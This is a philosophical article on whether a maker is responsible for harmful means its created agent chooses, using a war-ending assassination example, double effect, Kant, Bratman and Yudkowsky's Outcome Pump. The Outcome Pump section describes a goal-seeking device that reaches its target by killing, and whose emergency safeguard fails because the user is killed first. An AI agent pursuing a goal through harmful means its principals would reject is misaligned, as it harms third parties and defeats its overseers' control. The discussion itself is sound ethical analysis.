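# Moral responsibility for the means used by an agent one creates

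## What it is to make an agent for a purpose

Moral responsibility for the means used by an agent one creates is a problem in moral philosophy. It arises when someone creates a new being or system to achieve a result, and the new agent achieves it by doing something that would have been wrong for its creator to do. The problem has long been raised about gods and their creatures, and more recently about machines. Discussions of it draw on debates about free will, intention and the law of hired agents. The creator, whether a god, a person or an organisation, is the *maker*, and the agent it creates to get something done is the *made agent*.

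Someone who wants something done can usually do it themselves or ask somebody else, rather than make an agent to do it. Doing it themselves leaves little doubt about who is responsible for the means, while asking somebody else raises familiar questions about accomplices and employers. Making an agent is a stranger case, because the maker may have chosen the preferences the agent later acts on.

### One killing, six cases

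In a constructed example, two countries have fought for years, and a maker creates an agent to end the war. An assembly must ratify the peace treaty, and the only obstacle is a party leader who vetoes it at every vote. He commands no troops and carries no weapon. The agent kills him, the treaty passes and the fighting stops. The example uses a politician because most people would think it wrong for the maker to shoot him, even to end a war, whereas the other side might have had every right to shoot a general at the front.

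The story so far leaves out what the maker asked for and what the maker knew. If the maker told the agent to end the war by killing the leader, the killing is a *specified means*. If the maker asked only for an end to the war, but had watched the agent long enough to know that it would kill the leader, the killing is a *foreseen means*, which the maker knew about but did not choose. If the maker asked only for an end to the war and did not foresee that the agent would kill anyone, perhaps expecting it to negotiate, the killing is an *open means*. This last category covers a wide range of makers, from one who tested the agent for years and was still surprised to one who never considered how an agent with a single goal would end a war.

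It also matters what sort of agent the maker made. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) notes that if Tommy destroys Marvin's house, the right verdict depends on whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being. A *moral agent* is a being that can have duties and can deserve blame or praise for how it meets them. A mere mechanism is not a moral agent, however cleverly it selects means. Semler distinguishes beings whose acts can be wrong from beings who can also be responsible for them; in the six cases below, "moral agent" means the second kind. In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu (2023) classed the autonomous machines of their day as mechanisms because such machines cannot have moral duties or respond to them. Semler reached a similar verdict on the AI systems that existed at the start of 2025, but argued that an artificial moral agent is possible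 in principle.

| The killing is | The made agent is a mere mechanism | The made agent is a moral agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | The maker sets a device to kill the leader, and it does. | The maker creates a being whose task is to kill the leader, and it chooses to carry the task out. |
| Foreseen | The maker sets a device to end the war, knowing that it will kill the leader. | The maker creates a being to end the war, knowing that it will decide to kill the leader. |
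| Open | The maker sets a device to end the war and does not expect it to kill. | The maker creates a being to end the war and does not expect it to decide on killing. |

Building a mechanism to kill the leader is much like setting a trap, and few people would blame anyone but the maker. A maker who creates a moral agent, asks it to bring about peace and is appalled at what it does is more like the parent of a grown child who commits a murder. The arguments are mostly about how much of that difference comes from what the maker knew and how much from the kind of thing the maker created.

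### Ends, means and side effects

An *end* is what someone acts for, and a *means* is what they do or bring about in order to get it. In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe offers a test for the words "in order to". A person does P in order that Q only if they would treat admitting "but if P, Q won't happen" as incompatible with having the intention. A maker who specifies the killing so that the war will end cannot keep intending it for that purpose while conceding that the leader's death will not end the war. A *side effect* plays no such part in the plan. Suppose the agent uses a bomb that also kills the leader's driver. The driver's death does nothing to bring about the treaty, and peace would have come even if he had survived.

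Much of the moral interest in this distinction comes from the doctrine of double effect, which holds that one may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though one may not cause it as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two bombers who will kill the same number of civilians. The terror bomber wants the deaths because they will weaken the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber wants to destroy a military target and knows that civilians will die. The doctrine permits only the tactical bombing, and only if the good at stake is large enough and the bomber keeps the harm as small as he can. A death is therefore not excused merely because it was foreseen but unintended. For example, a doctor cannot defend giving a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones by saying that the aim was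 pain relief. Some harms are also permissible as means, such as a surgeon's amputation of a limb.

The killing is hard to classify under double effect when the maker foresees it. Unlike the driver's death, the leader's death brings about the peace, and for the made agent it is clearly a means. But the maker did not choose it. Double effect classifies the results of one person's act, whereas here the maker sets the end and the made agent chooses the means.

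Anscombe describes a similar division of labour in a story reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*. A man pumps water into the drinking-water tank of a house where party chiefs are staying with their families. The chiefs are exterminating the Jews and may be planning a world war. Someone else has poisoned the source, calculating that good men will take power once the chiefs are dead, and has told the man at the pump all of this. The man is moving his arm, pumping water, tapping out a clicking rhythm and poisoning a household, and all of these describe a single action. Anscombe argues that the action is intentional under some of these descriptions and not others, and that we can find out which by asking "Why?" If the man gives a reason, the action is intentional under that description, but if he replies that he was not aware of doing it, the question does not apply.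 As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a series of such questions also puts the descriptions in order, from moving an arm to pumping to refilling the water supply.

One can question the maker in the same way. Asked why they are making the agent, the maker answers that they want to end the war. If the maker specified the killing, there is an intermediate step, since they are making the agent so that it will kill the leader and thereby end the war. If the maker left the means open, they have no such step to give, and if asked "why are you making a killer?" they can honestly reply that they didn't know they were. A maker who foresaw the killing cannot say that, but may still insist that the killing was no part of their reason for making the agent.

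A maker might use labels of this kind self-servingly, claiming that the aim was only to remove the veto and that the death was a regrettable side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Some harms are so closely connected to the chosen means that whoever chose the means seems to have intended the harm too, but there is no agreed way to tell which harms these are. Ordinary judgement is not neutral either, since Joshua Knobe's research shows that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The six cases therefore have to specify what the maker chose and knew before anyone judges whether the maker did wrong.

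### Causing a harm, being to blame for it, owing repair for it

In all six cases the maker is a cause of the leader's death, at least in the sense that without the maker there would have been no agent and no killing. But this does little to establish whether the maker deserves blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates causal from moral responsibility with two examples. A child can cause an outcome while still too young to deserve blame. An adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion may also be blameless, if there was no reason to expect one. Conversely, a maker whose agent shoots at the leader and misses has caused no death but may still deserve blame for sending the agent.

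Whether a maker owes repair is a separate question from whether the maker is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reports Helen Nissenbaum's advice to keep accountability apart from liability to compensate. The law already separates them for some products through strict liability, under which the injured party need not prove fault. Where liability does require fault, the entry uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's three conditions. The act must have caused the harm; it must have made harm inappropriately likely, whether on purpose or through negligence; and the harm must be of the sort that the act made likely. A maker who tested the agent for years and was still surprised by what it did probably does not meet the second condition. A maker who never considered the agent's methods may well meet all three. Even the careful maker, blameless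 or not, might owe something to the leader's family.

Blaming one party more also does not require blaming another less. John Ladd, another writer on computing whom the same entry cites, observes that one person's responsibility does not rule out that of others. If the made agent is a moral agent and is guilty of murder, we cannot tell from that alone how guilty the maker is.

### Making and hiring

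The nearest familiar relationship is that of a principal who engages an agent, which lawyers define precisely. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agency relationship arises when one person shows assent to another's acting on their behalf and under their control, and the other person consents to do so. DeMott and Tan (2025), in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine*, stress that the relationship is consensual and also fiduciary, meaning that the agent owes the principal loyalty. They add that the legal definition does not necessarily fit everything that people in business and academia call agency. The legal relationship requires two people who already exist and can each refuse to enter it.

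People who hire agents often leave the choice of means to them. Under the Restatement's section 2.02, which Open Casebook reproduces, an agent has authority to do what the principal designated or implied, and also what is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives as the agent reasonably understands them. An envoy told only to "end the war" may therefore book hotels and hire interpreters without asking, but would have to read the instruction very oddly to think it authorized an assassination. The envoy stays within bounds largely because he or she came to the job with a conscience and a normal understanding of what people mean.

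The law also treats principals, in their dealings with third parties, as knowing what their agents know about the job. DeMott and Tan call this a legal fiction, and it would be a poor basis for moral blame. A made agent may know that it is about to kill the leader when its maker does not, so the open version is still different from the foreseen one.

Someone who hires an envoy has to accept the envoy's conscience as it is, but someone who makes an agent may be able to decide what it will care about and whether it will have a conscience at all. Parents fall somewhere in between. They bring people into existence and shape them, but they cannot simply select a child's values, and they seldom have a particular job in mind.

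The other difference is that the made agent would not otherwise exist, so there was nobody to accept or refuse the arrangement. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) argues that the makers of artificial beings with minds like ours would therefore probably owe them more than people owe to human strangers, something closer to what a parent owes a child or a god owes a creature. A later chapter by Schwitzgebel and Garza, *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, warns of the temptation to create such beings with a preinstalled desire to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their creators. A being like that would agree to the job, but its maker would have designed it to agree.

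### The moral theories in play

A skilful enough maker might fix an agent's values and circumstances so exactly that all its choices followed from them. *Determinism* is the thesis that every event, including every human choice, likewise follows inevitably from the past and the laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out two reasons for thinking that determinism would rule out free will: nobody could do otherwise than they do, and nobody would be the ultimate source of their actions.

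*Compatibilism* is the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, and *incompatibilism* is the view that they cannot. Older compatibilists relied on the difference between causation and compulsion. A man in chains or at gunpoint is unfree because something stops him from acting as he chooses, but an agent made with built-in values may face no such obstacle. In this debate, Alfred Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who creates a man called Ernie so that he will do one particular deed.

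Moral theories also disagree about the killing itself. *Consequentialists* judge a choice by the states of affairs it brings about. They generally hold that everyone has reason to promote good states of affairs, whoever produces them, so for them it makes no difference in itself whether the maker or the made agent kills the leader.

A *constraint* is a moral rule that forbids an act, such as killing, even when the act would produce a better outcome. The usual example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), is a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing one healthy patient for his organs. Those who accept the constraint say the surgeon must not do it. On the most familiar accounts, each person must follow the rule themselves, even when breaking it would prevent several other people from breaking it. If the rule forbids each of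 us to kill, it is unclear whether someone breaks it by making an agent that kills.

Philosophers have taken four views of people who make an agent for a purpose. The first is that the maker is fully responsible for the means the agent uses, as if the maker had used them personally. The second is that the agent's own choice, if it can make one, limits the maker's responsibility. Francis and Karhu defend a third view, that making an agent can change what is permissible, so that one may sometimes make a machine to do what it would be wrong to do oneself. The fourth is that making a servant, usually an artificial one in these discussions, wrongs the servant. This last view is compatible with any of the others, since a maker may wrong both the made agent and the victim of the means it uses.

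## What willing an end says about the means

A maker might defend the killing of the party leader by arguing that anyone who really wants peace has to want whatever peace requires, so nobody who shares the goal can consistently object to the killing. This defence relies on a principle about ends and means that Immanuel Kant formulated in the eighteenth century. Most philosophers accept some version of the principle, but it supports much less than the defence needs.

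### The instrumental principle

Kant argues in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* that whoever wills an end also wills, so far as reason governs what they do, any means to it that is indispensable and within their power. Philosophers call this the instrumental principle. Kant considers it analytic, or true because of what its terms mean. Someone who wills an end, rather than merely wishing for it, thinks of themselves as the one who will bring it about, and that involves using means. In his example from geometry, it takes mathematics to discover that the reliable way to bisect a line is to draw two arcs from its endpoints. But someone who knows that nothing else will work, and who fully wills to bisect the line, also wills to draw the arcs.

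The maker would struggle to show that the leader's death is indispensable to peace. The leader vetoes the treaty at every vote, but he might change his mind, lose his seat or accept a concession. As long as any of these would get the treaty through, a person can will the peace wholeheartedly without willing his death. Brunero, discussing the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's theory of practical reason, observes that the usual requirement of means-end coherence covers only means that a person believes to be necessary, while Tenenbaum's principle also covers sufficient means. Even under the broader principle, a maker pursuing peace need not settle on a killing if a concession would be enough.

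Kant also held that the principle applies whether or not the end is good. He remarks that a physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing one are of equal worth as far as skill goes, since each achieves its purpose perfectly. He adds that parents, not knowing what goals their children will have, make sure the children learn to do many things but commonly neglect to teach them which goals are worth having. Similarly, a maker who gives an agent great skill and a single end has not taught it which ends are worth having.

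Suppose, though, that killing the leader really is the only way to end the war. Whether a maker who wills the peace ought then to kill him depends on how we read "ought". On a strong reading, anybody who wills an end ought to take the necessary means. On a weaker reading, people ought only to avoid willing an end while refusing the necessary means, and they can avoid this equally well by giving up the end. The poisoner is a good reason to prefer the weaker reading, since it would be strange if a man acquired a duty to poison his uncle simply by setting his heart on it.

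White (2020), in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, describes a similar worry about reasons, a "bootstrapping" objection to theories on which intending an end directly provides a reason to take the means. If those theories were right, it seems, people could create reasons just by making up their minds. White thinks the obvious alternative, that the reasons for the means come entirely from whatever makes the end worth pursuing, gives unacceptable results when someone has several permissible options. For example, a maker might reasonably use their talents either to end the war or to fight an epidemic. If the choice makes no difference to the maker's reasons, the maker has as much reason to order vaccines after choosing to end the war as before.

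Neither account helps the maker's defence much. Even if intending peace gives some reason to kill the leader, the moral objection to killing could easily outweigh it.

### Plans that somebody else completes

People seldom know all their means when they adopt an end. The philosopher Michael Bratman starts his theory of intention from this fact, treating intentions as partial plans that we fill in later. In *The Stability of Intentions*, he says that these plans must be consistent with one another and with the planner's beliefs, and that the planner must add sub-plans about means as the time for action approaches. Someone who plans to be in another city tomorrow morning and knows they must book a train tonight, but makes no plan to book one, shows what Bratman calls means-end incoherence. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's essays,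 adds that on his view a planner needs a special reason to abandon a plan they have adopted.

Plans also affect how people deliberate. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman describes them as posing problems about means, filtering the possible solutions and guiding action. The filtering matters most here. If a woman has decided to end the war herself, the veto is a problem she has to solve, and shooting the leader would solve it. But she has a settled policy against murder, so she never seriously considers shooting him.

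Now suppose she makes an agent to end the war. Her plan is coherent as soon as it includes making the agent, because the agent is her means. The agent, instead of her, now has to decide what to do about the veto, and it will filter the solutions using its own commitments, if it has any. Her policy against murder governs her own plans and will not affect the agent's unless she builds in something similar, whereas a hired envoy would already have such a policy.

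Some philosophers would object that people can intend only their own actions, so the maker could intend to create the agent but not, strictly speaking, anything the agent does. *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?* (Ferrero 2013) argues against this restriction. In Ferrero's view, the person with the intention has to start the effort, but the goal can be a long way off and can include what other people do. He counts relying on other agents among the normal skills of pursuing a goal. He even allows that someone can achieve a goal by watching events go the right way, ready to step in but never needing to.

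If Ferrero is right, a maker can intend the leader's death even though the agent they create will do the killing. So a maker who specified the killing could not excuse themselves by claiming that they intended only to build an agent.

### Double effect when there are two agents

The doctrine of double effect is stricter about harm as a means than about harm as a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who held that a man may kill an attacker if he intends to save his own life and uses no more violence than he needs. The entry also gives four conditions from the New Catholic Encyclopedia:

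- The act must be good in itself, or at least morally indifferent.
- The person may not will the bad effect, and should avoid it if they could get the good effect without it.
- The good effect must come directly from the act, and not by way of the bad effect.
- The good must be desirable enough to compensate for the harm.

Bratman was interested in the psychology behind the doctrine. In his version of the two bombers, quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Terror Bomber targets a school and Strategic Bomber targets the munitions plant next door. Strategic Bomber has worried a lot about the children he will kill, and has concluded that destroying the plant is worth it. On the common-sense view, as Bratman describes it, only Terror Bomber intends to kill the children.

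The planning theory helps explain why. If the school closes for a holiday, Terror Bomber must find another date or target, while Strategic Bomber can drop his bombs as planned and will presumably be relieved.

A maker who specified the killing is in Terror Bomber's position. If the leader hides where the agent cannot reach him, the maker has to revise the agent's instructions. Some makers did not specify the killing but expect it, and believe the agent would get the treaty through in another way if it could not find the leader. They do not need to do anything if he hides. Other makers know that killing is the only method their agent has. Their plan fails if he hides, so they were counting on his death.

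By Kant's reasoning, makers who count on the killing also will it, even if they regret it, just as the geometer wills the arcs. One could object that Kant was discussing a person's own actions, and that counting on a murder differs from planning one. But the difference looks small when the maker created the murderer knowing that it could succeed only by killing.

A maker who foresaw the killing but was not relying on it seems to meet the condition about what a person wills. But the leader's death still brought about the peace, which violates the condition about causal order. The two conditions usually give the same answer when one person both makes a plan and carries it out. They give different answers here because the made agent adopted the means and the maker only knew that it would. The New Catholic Encyclopedia explains the condition about causal order by saying that anyone who broke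 it "would be using a bad means to a good end", but one can reasonably doubt whether this maker used the killing or merely benefited from it.

An open killing hardly falls under the doctrine, because double effect concerns harms that someone foresees. But the maker did run a risk, and some of the refinements that defenders have added to the doctrine also apply to risks. According to Peter Cataldo's account, reported in the Stanford entry, the Catholic tradition weighs a bad effect partly by how certain it is and how strong the obligation to prevent it is. The entry also endorses Michael Walzer's argument that people who foresee causing harm must accept extra risk to themselves, or forgo some of the benefit, to reduce it. A maker could do something similar by forbidding the agent to use violence and accepting that peace may take longer.

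### The problem of closeness

The maker who specified the killing may still argue that the peace required only an empty seat in the assembly. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, discusses a similar argument that the philosopher Jonathan Bennett made about the terror bomber. Bennett argued that the civilians need only look dead to demoralise the enemy, so their actual deaths are not the bomber's means. Delaney replies that something has to make them look dead, and that this bomber chose to do it by killing them when he might have used holograms. The same reply works against the maker, who emptied the seat by having its occupant killed.

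Mark Johnston devised a harder case. An evil enemy sits in an impregnable fortress and follows events on screens that show only whether nuclear weapons have gone off over civilian targets. The other side detonates some weapons over civilians, and the enemy surrenders. The detonations were enough to produce the surrender, and the deaths contributed nothing. Suppose, in a parallel case for the maker, that the leader casts his veto with a transmitter implanted in his heart, and the maker specifies that the transmitter be destroyed. Peace depends on the transmitter's destruction, not on the leader's death. Few people would believe a maker who claimed not to have intended the death, but it is hard to explain what is wrong with the claim.

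Delaney considers an easy fix for Johnston's case, which is to stipulate that anyone who tries to make something appear true, foreseeing that doing so will make it true, counts as intending to make it true. He rejects this because it bends the ordinary meaning of "intend" to rescue the doctrine. He also warns against "backsolving", which means deciding first which acts are permissible and then classifying their effects as intended or foreseen to match.

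Delaney suggests that some effects are so tightly linked that a rational person cannot intend one without intending the other. In his example, borrowed from H. L. A. Hart and Philippa Foot, a fat man is blocking the airway of a vault with two safecrackers inside. If they set out to dismember him to get air, they intend to kill him, even though his death itself does nothing for them. *Quinn on Double Effect*, by Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, begins with a saying from the Talmud that makes the same point, that nobody can cut off a chicken's head and then deny responsibility for its death. Delaney concedes that, as far as he knows, nobody has turned this feeling of closeness into a precise standard, so he endorses it only with reservations.

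According to the Stanford entry, Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether someone deliberately involved the victim in something in order to further a purpose by that involvement, and whether the harm came at least partly from this. The person need not have intended the harm itself. Destroying a transmitter inside a man's heart clearly involves him in this way, but a bomb that also happens to kill his driver does not involve the driver in this way. Quinn held that such direct harm takes a greater benefit to justify, though he did not hold that it is always wrong.

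Quinn's test is more helpful for judging the made agent, which directly involves the leader, than for judging the maker. A maker who only foresaw the killing has deliberately involved the made agent, but Quinn's definition does not settle whether that counts as involving the leader.

### "By any means"

Suppose the maker's only instruction is to end the war by any means. The maker surely does not intend every means the phrase covers. It covers both persuading the leader to drop his veto and killing him before he can drop it, and nobody can plan to do both. Bratman's consistency requirement would make it irrational to intend them together, yet giving the instruction need not be irrational.

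The maker may still have a conditional intention, which is a commitment about what to do if a certain situation arises, such as "If killing him is what it takes, kill him." A maker who thought of killing and decided to leave it available has made this kind of commitment, much like a burglar who brings a gun in case the owner is at home. If the burglar finds the owner at home and shoots him, he cannot claim that the shooting was never part of the plan.

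At least one interpretation of Kant goes further, holding that to will an end is to will doing whatever is necessary to bring it about. On that view, if killing is the only route to peace, a maker who wills the peace has already willed the killing, and the words "by any means" would add nothing. The words add a great deal when there are other routes, because they are then, in Bratman's terms, an instruction not to filter, and the agent need not prefer the harmless routes.

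A maker who never thought of killing is in a different position, even if they used the same words. People say "by any means" loosely, just as parents say they would do anything for a quiet evening. Such a maker has no intention to kill, conditional or otherwise, and has only run a risk. Saying that they *accepted* the risk would give them too much credit, because Strategic Bomber weighed the children's deaths before accepting them and this maker weighed nothing.

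One way to tell these makers apart is to imagine the agent asking whether the instruction includes killing. A maker who would have answered "of course not" carelessly took a risk, while one who would have answered "if you must" had a conditional intention. Others would have answered "don't tell me", and they keep the instruction vague so that they will have nothing to confess. It seems wrong to treat them more leniently than makers who openly give permission. A later section describes an experiment on setting goals for a machine that bears on how readily people use vagueness in this way.

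### The Outcome Pump

A created agent has to choose its means, but one can imagine a device that delivers an end without choosing anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes such a device, called the Outcome Pump. It is not sentient, and it contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If you connect it to a coin, specify heads and flip the coin, you will see heads. The pump cannot break the laws of physics, and if you ask for something too improbable, it will break down before the outcome happens.

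The user can also grade outcomes by giving each its own probability of a reset. In Yudkowsky's example, heads causes a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, so a fair coin comes up tails with odds of 99 to 1. In general, if P(x) is the ordinary chance of an outcome x, and r(x) is the chance that x triggers a reset, the chance of x with the pump running is

P(x)(1 − r(x)) ÷ the sum of P(y)(1 − r(y)) over all possible outcomes y.

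Yudkowsky then imagines that your elderly mother is inside a burning building. You use a wheelchair and cannot go in after her, and nobody is near enough to hear you shout. The pump does not understand English, so you cannot ask it to save her. You hold up a photograph of her head and shoulders, use the pump's scanners to pick out the rest of her body, and set the chance of a reset to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. Then you press Enter. The gas main explodes, killing her and throwing her body high into the air, away from where the centre of the building was.

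Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose that there are only three possibilities:

| What happens to the mother | Ordinary chance | Chance of escaping a reset | Chance with the pump running |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 98.9% | 1 in a billion | About 0.1% |
| A passer-by carries her a short distance | 1% | 1 in a million | About 1% |
| An explosion throws her a long way | 0.1% | 1 in a thousand | About 99% |

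The passer-by was initially ten times more likely than the explosion. But the user rewarded distance and set no penalty for her death. The explosion scored so much better on distance that it became almost certain.

The device has a safeguard called the Emergency Regret Button, and every wish includes an enormous penalty for outcomes in which the user presses it. The user in the story reaches for the button, but a flaming beam falls from the sky and crushes them before they can press it. Because the penalty applies only if the button is pressed, the safeguard doesn't distinguish between a user who is happy with the outcome and one who is dead.

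Yudkowsky next adds a penalty for any outcome in which the building explodes. This time the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He thinks the list of exceptions would have to grow until it covered the wisher's judgement of every possible course of events. The wisher wanted her to be alive, and also healthy and not traumatised. They would have accepted the death of the family dog if saving her required it, but would have preferred to avoid it. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A powerful genie is safe only if it shares the values that led someone to make the wish, and with such a genie there is hardly any need to wish.

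In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky objects to reading the story as a prediction that intelligent machines would fail to understand human values. The story is about how complex those values are, and the pump is not an artificial intelligence. His objection also matters for people who make agents, because an agent might know that its maker would be horrified by a killing and still kill, if that knowledge had no effect on its choices.

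Double effect's ban on using harm as a means would not have saved the mother. Her death did nothing to increase her distance from the building, so if a person had planned the explosion to move her away, her death would arguably have been a side effect, though the problem of closeness makes this debatable. The requirement to minimise harm would have ruled out the explosion. But to apply that requirement, the pump would need a description of which outcomes are harmful and how harmful they are, and the wisher had supplied only a distance.

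However, a maker may not need "an entire human morality" to avoid the worst outcomes. A wish for the mother to be outside, alive and unhurt would have ruled out both her death in the explosion and her death in the fall. It would not have protected the user, the dog or a stranger who died in the rescue, so Yudkowsky is right that it would not be safe. But it would have been much safer, and a maker can usually add a short list of prohibitions with little effort. Yudkowsky exempts genies that are not very powerful or intelligent. His argument is strongest for agents that can reach an end by routes their makers would never think of.

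Suppose someone sets the pump to reset time unless the treaty passes, without grading the outcomes. The ways the treaty could pass then keep their relative odds, so the most likely result is the route that was most likely to begin with. If the leader is stubborn, elderly and has a weak heart, that may well be a fatal heart attack. The owner has neither chosen his death nor foreseen it in particular. But an owner who understands the pump knows that it selects routes by how probable they are, not by whether they are harmless, and so can hardly claim to be surprised.

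### Unlimited power and leaving the decision to others

A person who could bring about anything might prefer to leave the choice to other people or to a newly created mind. Yudkowsky considered this in an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, who had accused him of wanting to take over the world. He asked what Hanson would do with unlimited power that he could use with perfect precision. Yudkowsky argued that doing nothing would also be a choice. Someone who could cure every sick person and does not has, in a sense, decided that they will stay sick. He said that people who leave the decision to others, saying it is not their place to decide, are responsible for the consequences of that too. He added that they should at least explain how leaving the decision to others differs from doing nothing.

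Unlimited power also removes the excuse of necessity, because its holder always has an alternative. Yudkowsky applied this to someone who builds an artificial intelligence and then offers the excuse that any intelligent being will pursue its own interests. A builder with unlimited power could have made a device with no interests, so the builder chose to create a being with interests of its own and must justify that choice.

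In his view, the holder of such power is not guilty of everything that happens. Murderers remain responsible for their murders, and a person who declines to act because they do not trust themselves with the power has done the right thing. He claimed only that handing over a decision is itself a decision, and that whoever makes it has to answer for it. How much they have to answer for depends partly on what they knew about the recipient, so leaving the fate of the war to a parliament is quite different from leaving it to an agent that will stop at nothing.

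### Whether an omnipotent maker needs harmful means

Theologians have faced the purest form of the problem, since the maker they consider is omnipotent and wholly good. Mackie (1955), in *Evil and Omnipotence*, argues that these two attributes are inconsistent with the existence of evil. His argument also assumes that a good being eliminates as much evil as it can and that an omnipotent being can do anything.

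One common answer to the problem of evil is that evil is a necessary means to good. Mackie thinks this answer implicitly abandons God's omnipotence. If God has to use evil to produce good, some causal law must prevent God from producing the good without it. People have to drill into a bad tooth to repair it because of how teeth and drills work. An omnipotent being would have no such constraint, and many believers hold that God made the causal laws.

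A better answer replaces causal necessity with logical necessity. Most theists accept that omnipotence does not include the power to do the logically impossible, and Mackie grants this for most of his argument. Some goods seem to involve an evil by their nature. Nobody can sympathise with suffering that does not exist, or be heroic where there is no danger. Mackie calls pain and misery first-order evils, and sympathy and heroism second-order goods. If these goods outweigh the evils they require, even an omnipotent and perfectly good being might permit some pain. Richard Swinburne makes a partly similar argument that natural evils let people learn what harm their actions or negligence will cause.

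Mackie's objection, which he calls fatal, is that there are also second-order evils, such as cruelty and cowardice, and that a God who cared so much about second-order goods ought to eliminate these evils too. One might try to justify cruelty by a third-order good that logically requires it, but then third-order evils would need justifying as well, and so on without end. Mackie notes that defenders usually then appeal to free will, and so to the idea that a created agent's own choices limit its creator's responsibility.

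The objection is powerful against anyone who wants to justify all the evil in the world in this way, but it does not refute the more limited claim that some particular goods logically require some particular harms. Makers can use that claim to test whether a harm is part of what they want or only a way of getting it. Somebody who wants an opponent to show courage under fire wants a situation that contains danger. Peace does not logically require the party leader's death, because the treaty could pass with him alive and voting for it. If the killing was necessary at all, it was only causally necessary, and that depended on the powers of the maker and the agent.

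### When a harmless route was available

Human makers are subject to causal laws, so they can sometimes truthfully say that they had no harmless way to reach an end. But suppose the agent killed the leader when it could have won him over with a concession on the border. Then the killing was not indispensable to peace, so Kant's principle did not commit the maker to it. Nor can the maker say that anyone who wanted peace had to want the killing.

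The maker's remaining defence depends on what they knew and could control. A maker who knew about the concession, and could easily have restricted the agent to peaceful methods, chose to leave killing as an option. The doctrine of double effect does not excuse them, even if the killing was not part of their plan, because it requires people to avoid a bad effect when they could get the good one without it. A maker who did not know about the concession has a better excuse, but only if they made a reasonable effort to find out whether something like it would work. Many people would expect a long search from someone about to release an agent that might kill.

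The harmless route may also be worse in other ways. Perhaps negotiating the concession would take six months, and a thousand soldiers would die in the meantime. A consequentialist would count those deaths against the delay and might prefer the killing. Someone who accepts a constraint against killing would say that the maker should have ruled out the killing and taken the slower route. Walzer's advice to forgo some of the benefit is hard to apply here because the benefit is other people's lives.

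A maker might also sincerely believe that killing is the only way and be wrong. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky argues that people should distrust such beliefs in themselves, because humans evolved to see their own selfish acts, especially seizures of power, as righteous and necessary. He therefore endorses a rule against murdering for the good of the group, even when it seems the group would benefit. He would not impose this rule on a society of artificial intelligences that made well-calibrated estimates. If a well-designed AI could only sacrifice one person or let five die, and judged the sacrifice right, he would not take this as a sign that something had gone wrong. But he would expect any decent superintelligence to find a better third option.

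If that expectation is right, necessity becomes a weaker excuse as created agents become more capable. A clumsy agent may have had no way to end the war except with a gun, but a brilliant one could probably have found out what the leader wanted and offered it to him. However, greater ability also gives an agent more harmful ways to reach its end. The Outcome Pump could have saved the mother through many harmless coincidences, but its owner gave it no reason to prefer a harmless rescue.

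## The view that the maker answers for the means as for its own acts

People who hold the maker fully responsible regard a made agent as a very elaborate instrument, and they count whatever a person does through an instrument as that person's own act. A man who shoots the party leader cannot blame his rifle. He would also be to blame if he fired it by remote control, or rigged up a device that fires when the leader walks past. People who hold this view see no reason for that to change when the device can choose the moment, then the weapon, and eventually the use of killing to end the war.

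A long series of small steps can still add up to a large difference, so defenders of the view also point to the maker's power over the agent's character. We blame people who hire assassins, even though they have no such power over the assassins, so it would be odd to blame the maker less. Defenders can also point out that if using an agent reduced a person's blame, people would exploit this. A murderer could escape part of the blame by killing with a machine, and more of it by building a more sophisticated one.

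### The innocent agent

Criminal courts dealt with a version of this problem long before machines could make choices. An adult sends a small child to take money from a till, or a poisoner asks an unsuspecting waiter to serve a poisoned glass. The child is too young to be guilty of a crime, and the waiter is not guilty because he does not know about the poison. That makes it hard to convict the adult or the poisoner as an accomplice, since an accomplice normally helps with someone else's crime. The common law therefore calls the child or the waiter an *innocent agent* and treats the person who used them as the principal, the one who committed the crime. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962 has a similar rule for anyone who, with the state of mind that the crime requires, causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to carry out the act.

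The English case *R v Michael* (1840) shows that the way a harm comes about may matter little to who is responsible for it. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave its nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse decided the baby did not need any and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where her five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges held that the mother had poisoned the baby just as if she had done it with her own hand, even though she had not planned on the boy's involvement.

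Moral philosophers could apply this reasoning almost unchanged to a specified killing. It also works for a maker who knew that the agent would kill. Under the Model Penal Code, knowingly causing a death is enough for murder, and since *R v Woollin* (1998) English juries may find that a defendant intended a death if it was virtually certain and the defendant knew it.

The doctrine does not cover a created agent that is a moral agent and understands what it is doing, because such an agent is not innocent. The next view addresses whether that agent's free choice breaks the causal link between the maker and the death. The doctrine also does not make someone a murderer merely for leaving the means open. The mother in *R v Michael* was guilty because she intended the baby's death, even though the poison reached the baby by an unexpected route. A maker who wanted peace and did not expect a killing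 lacked that intention.

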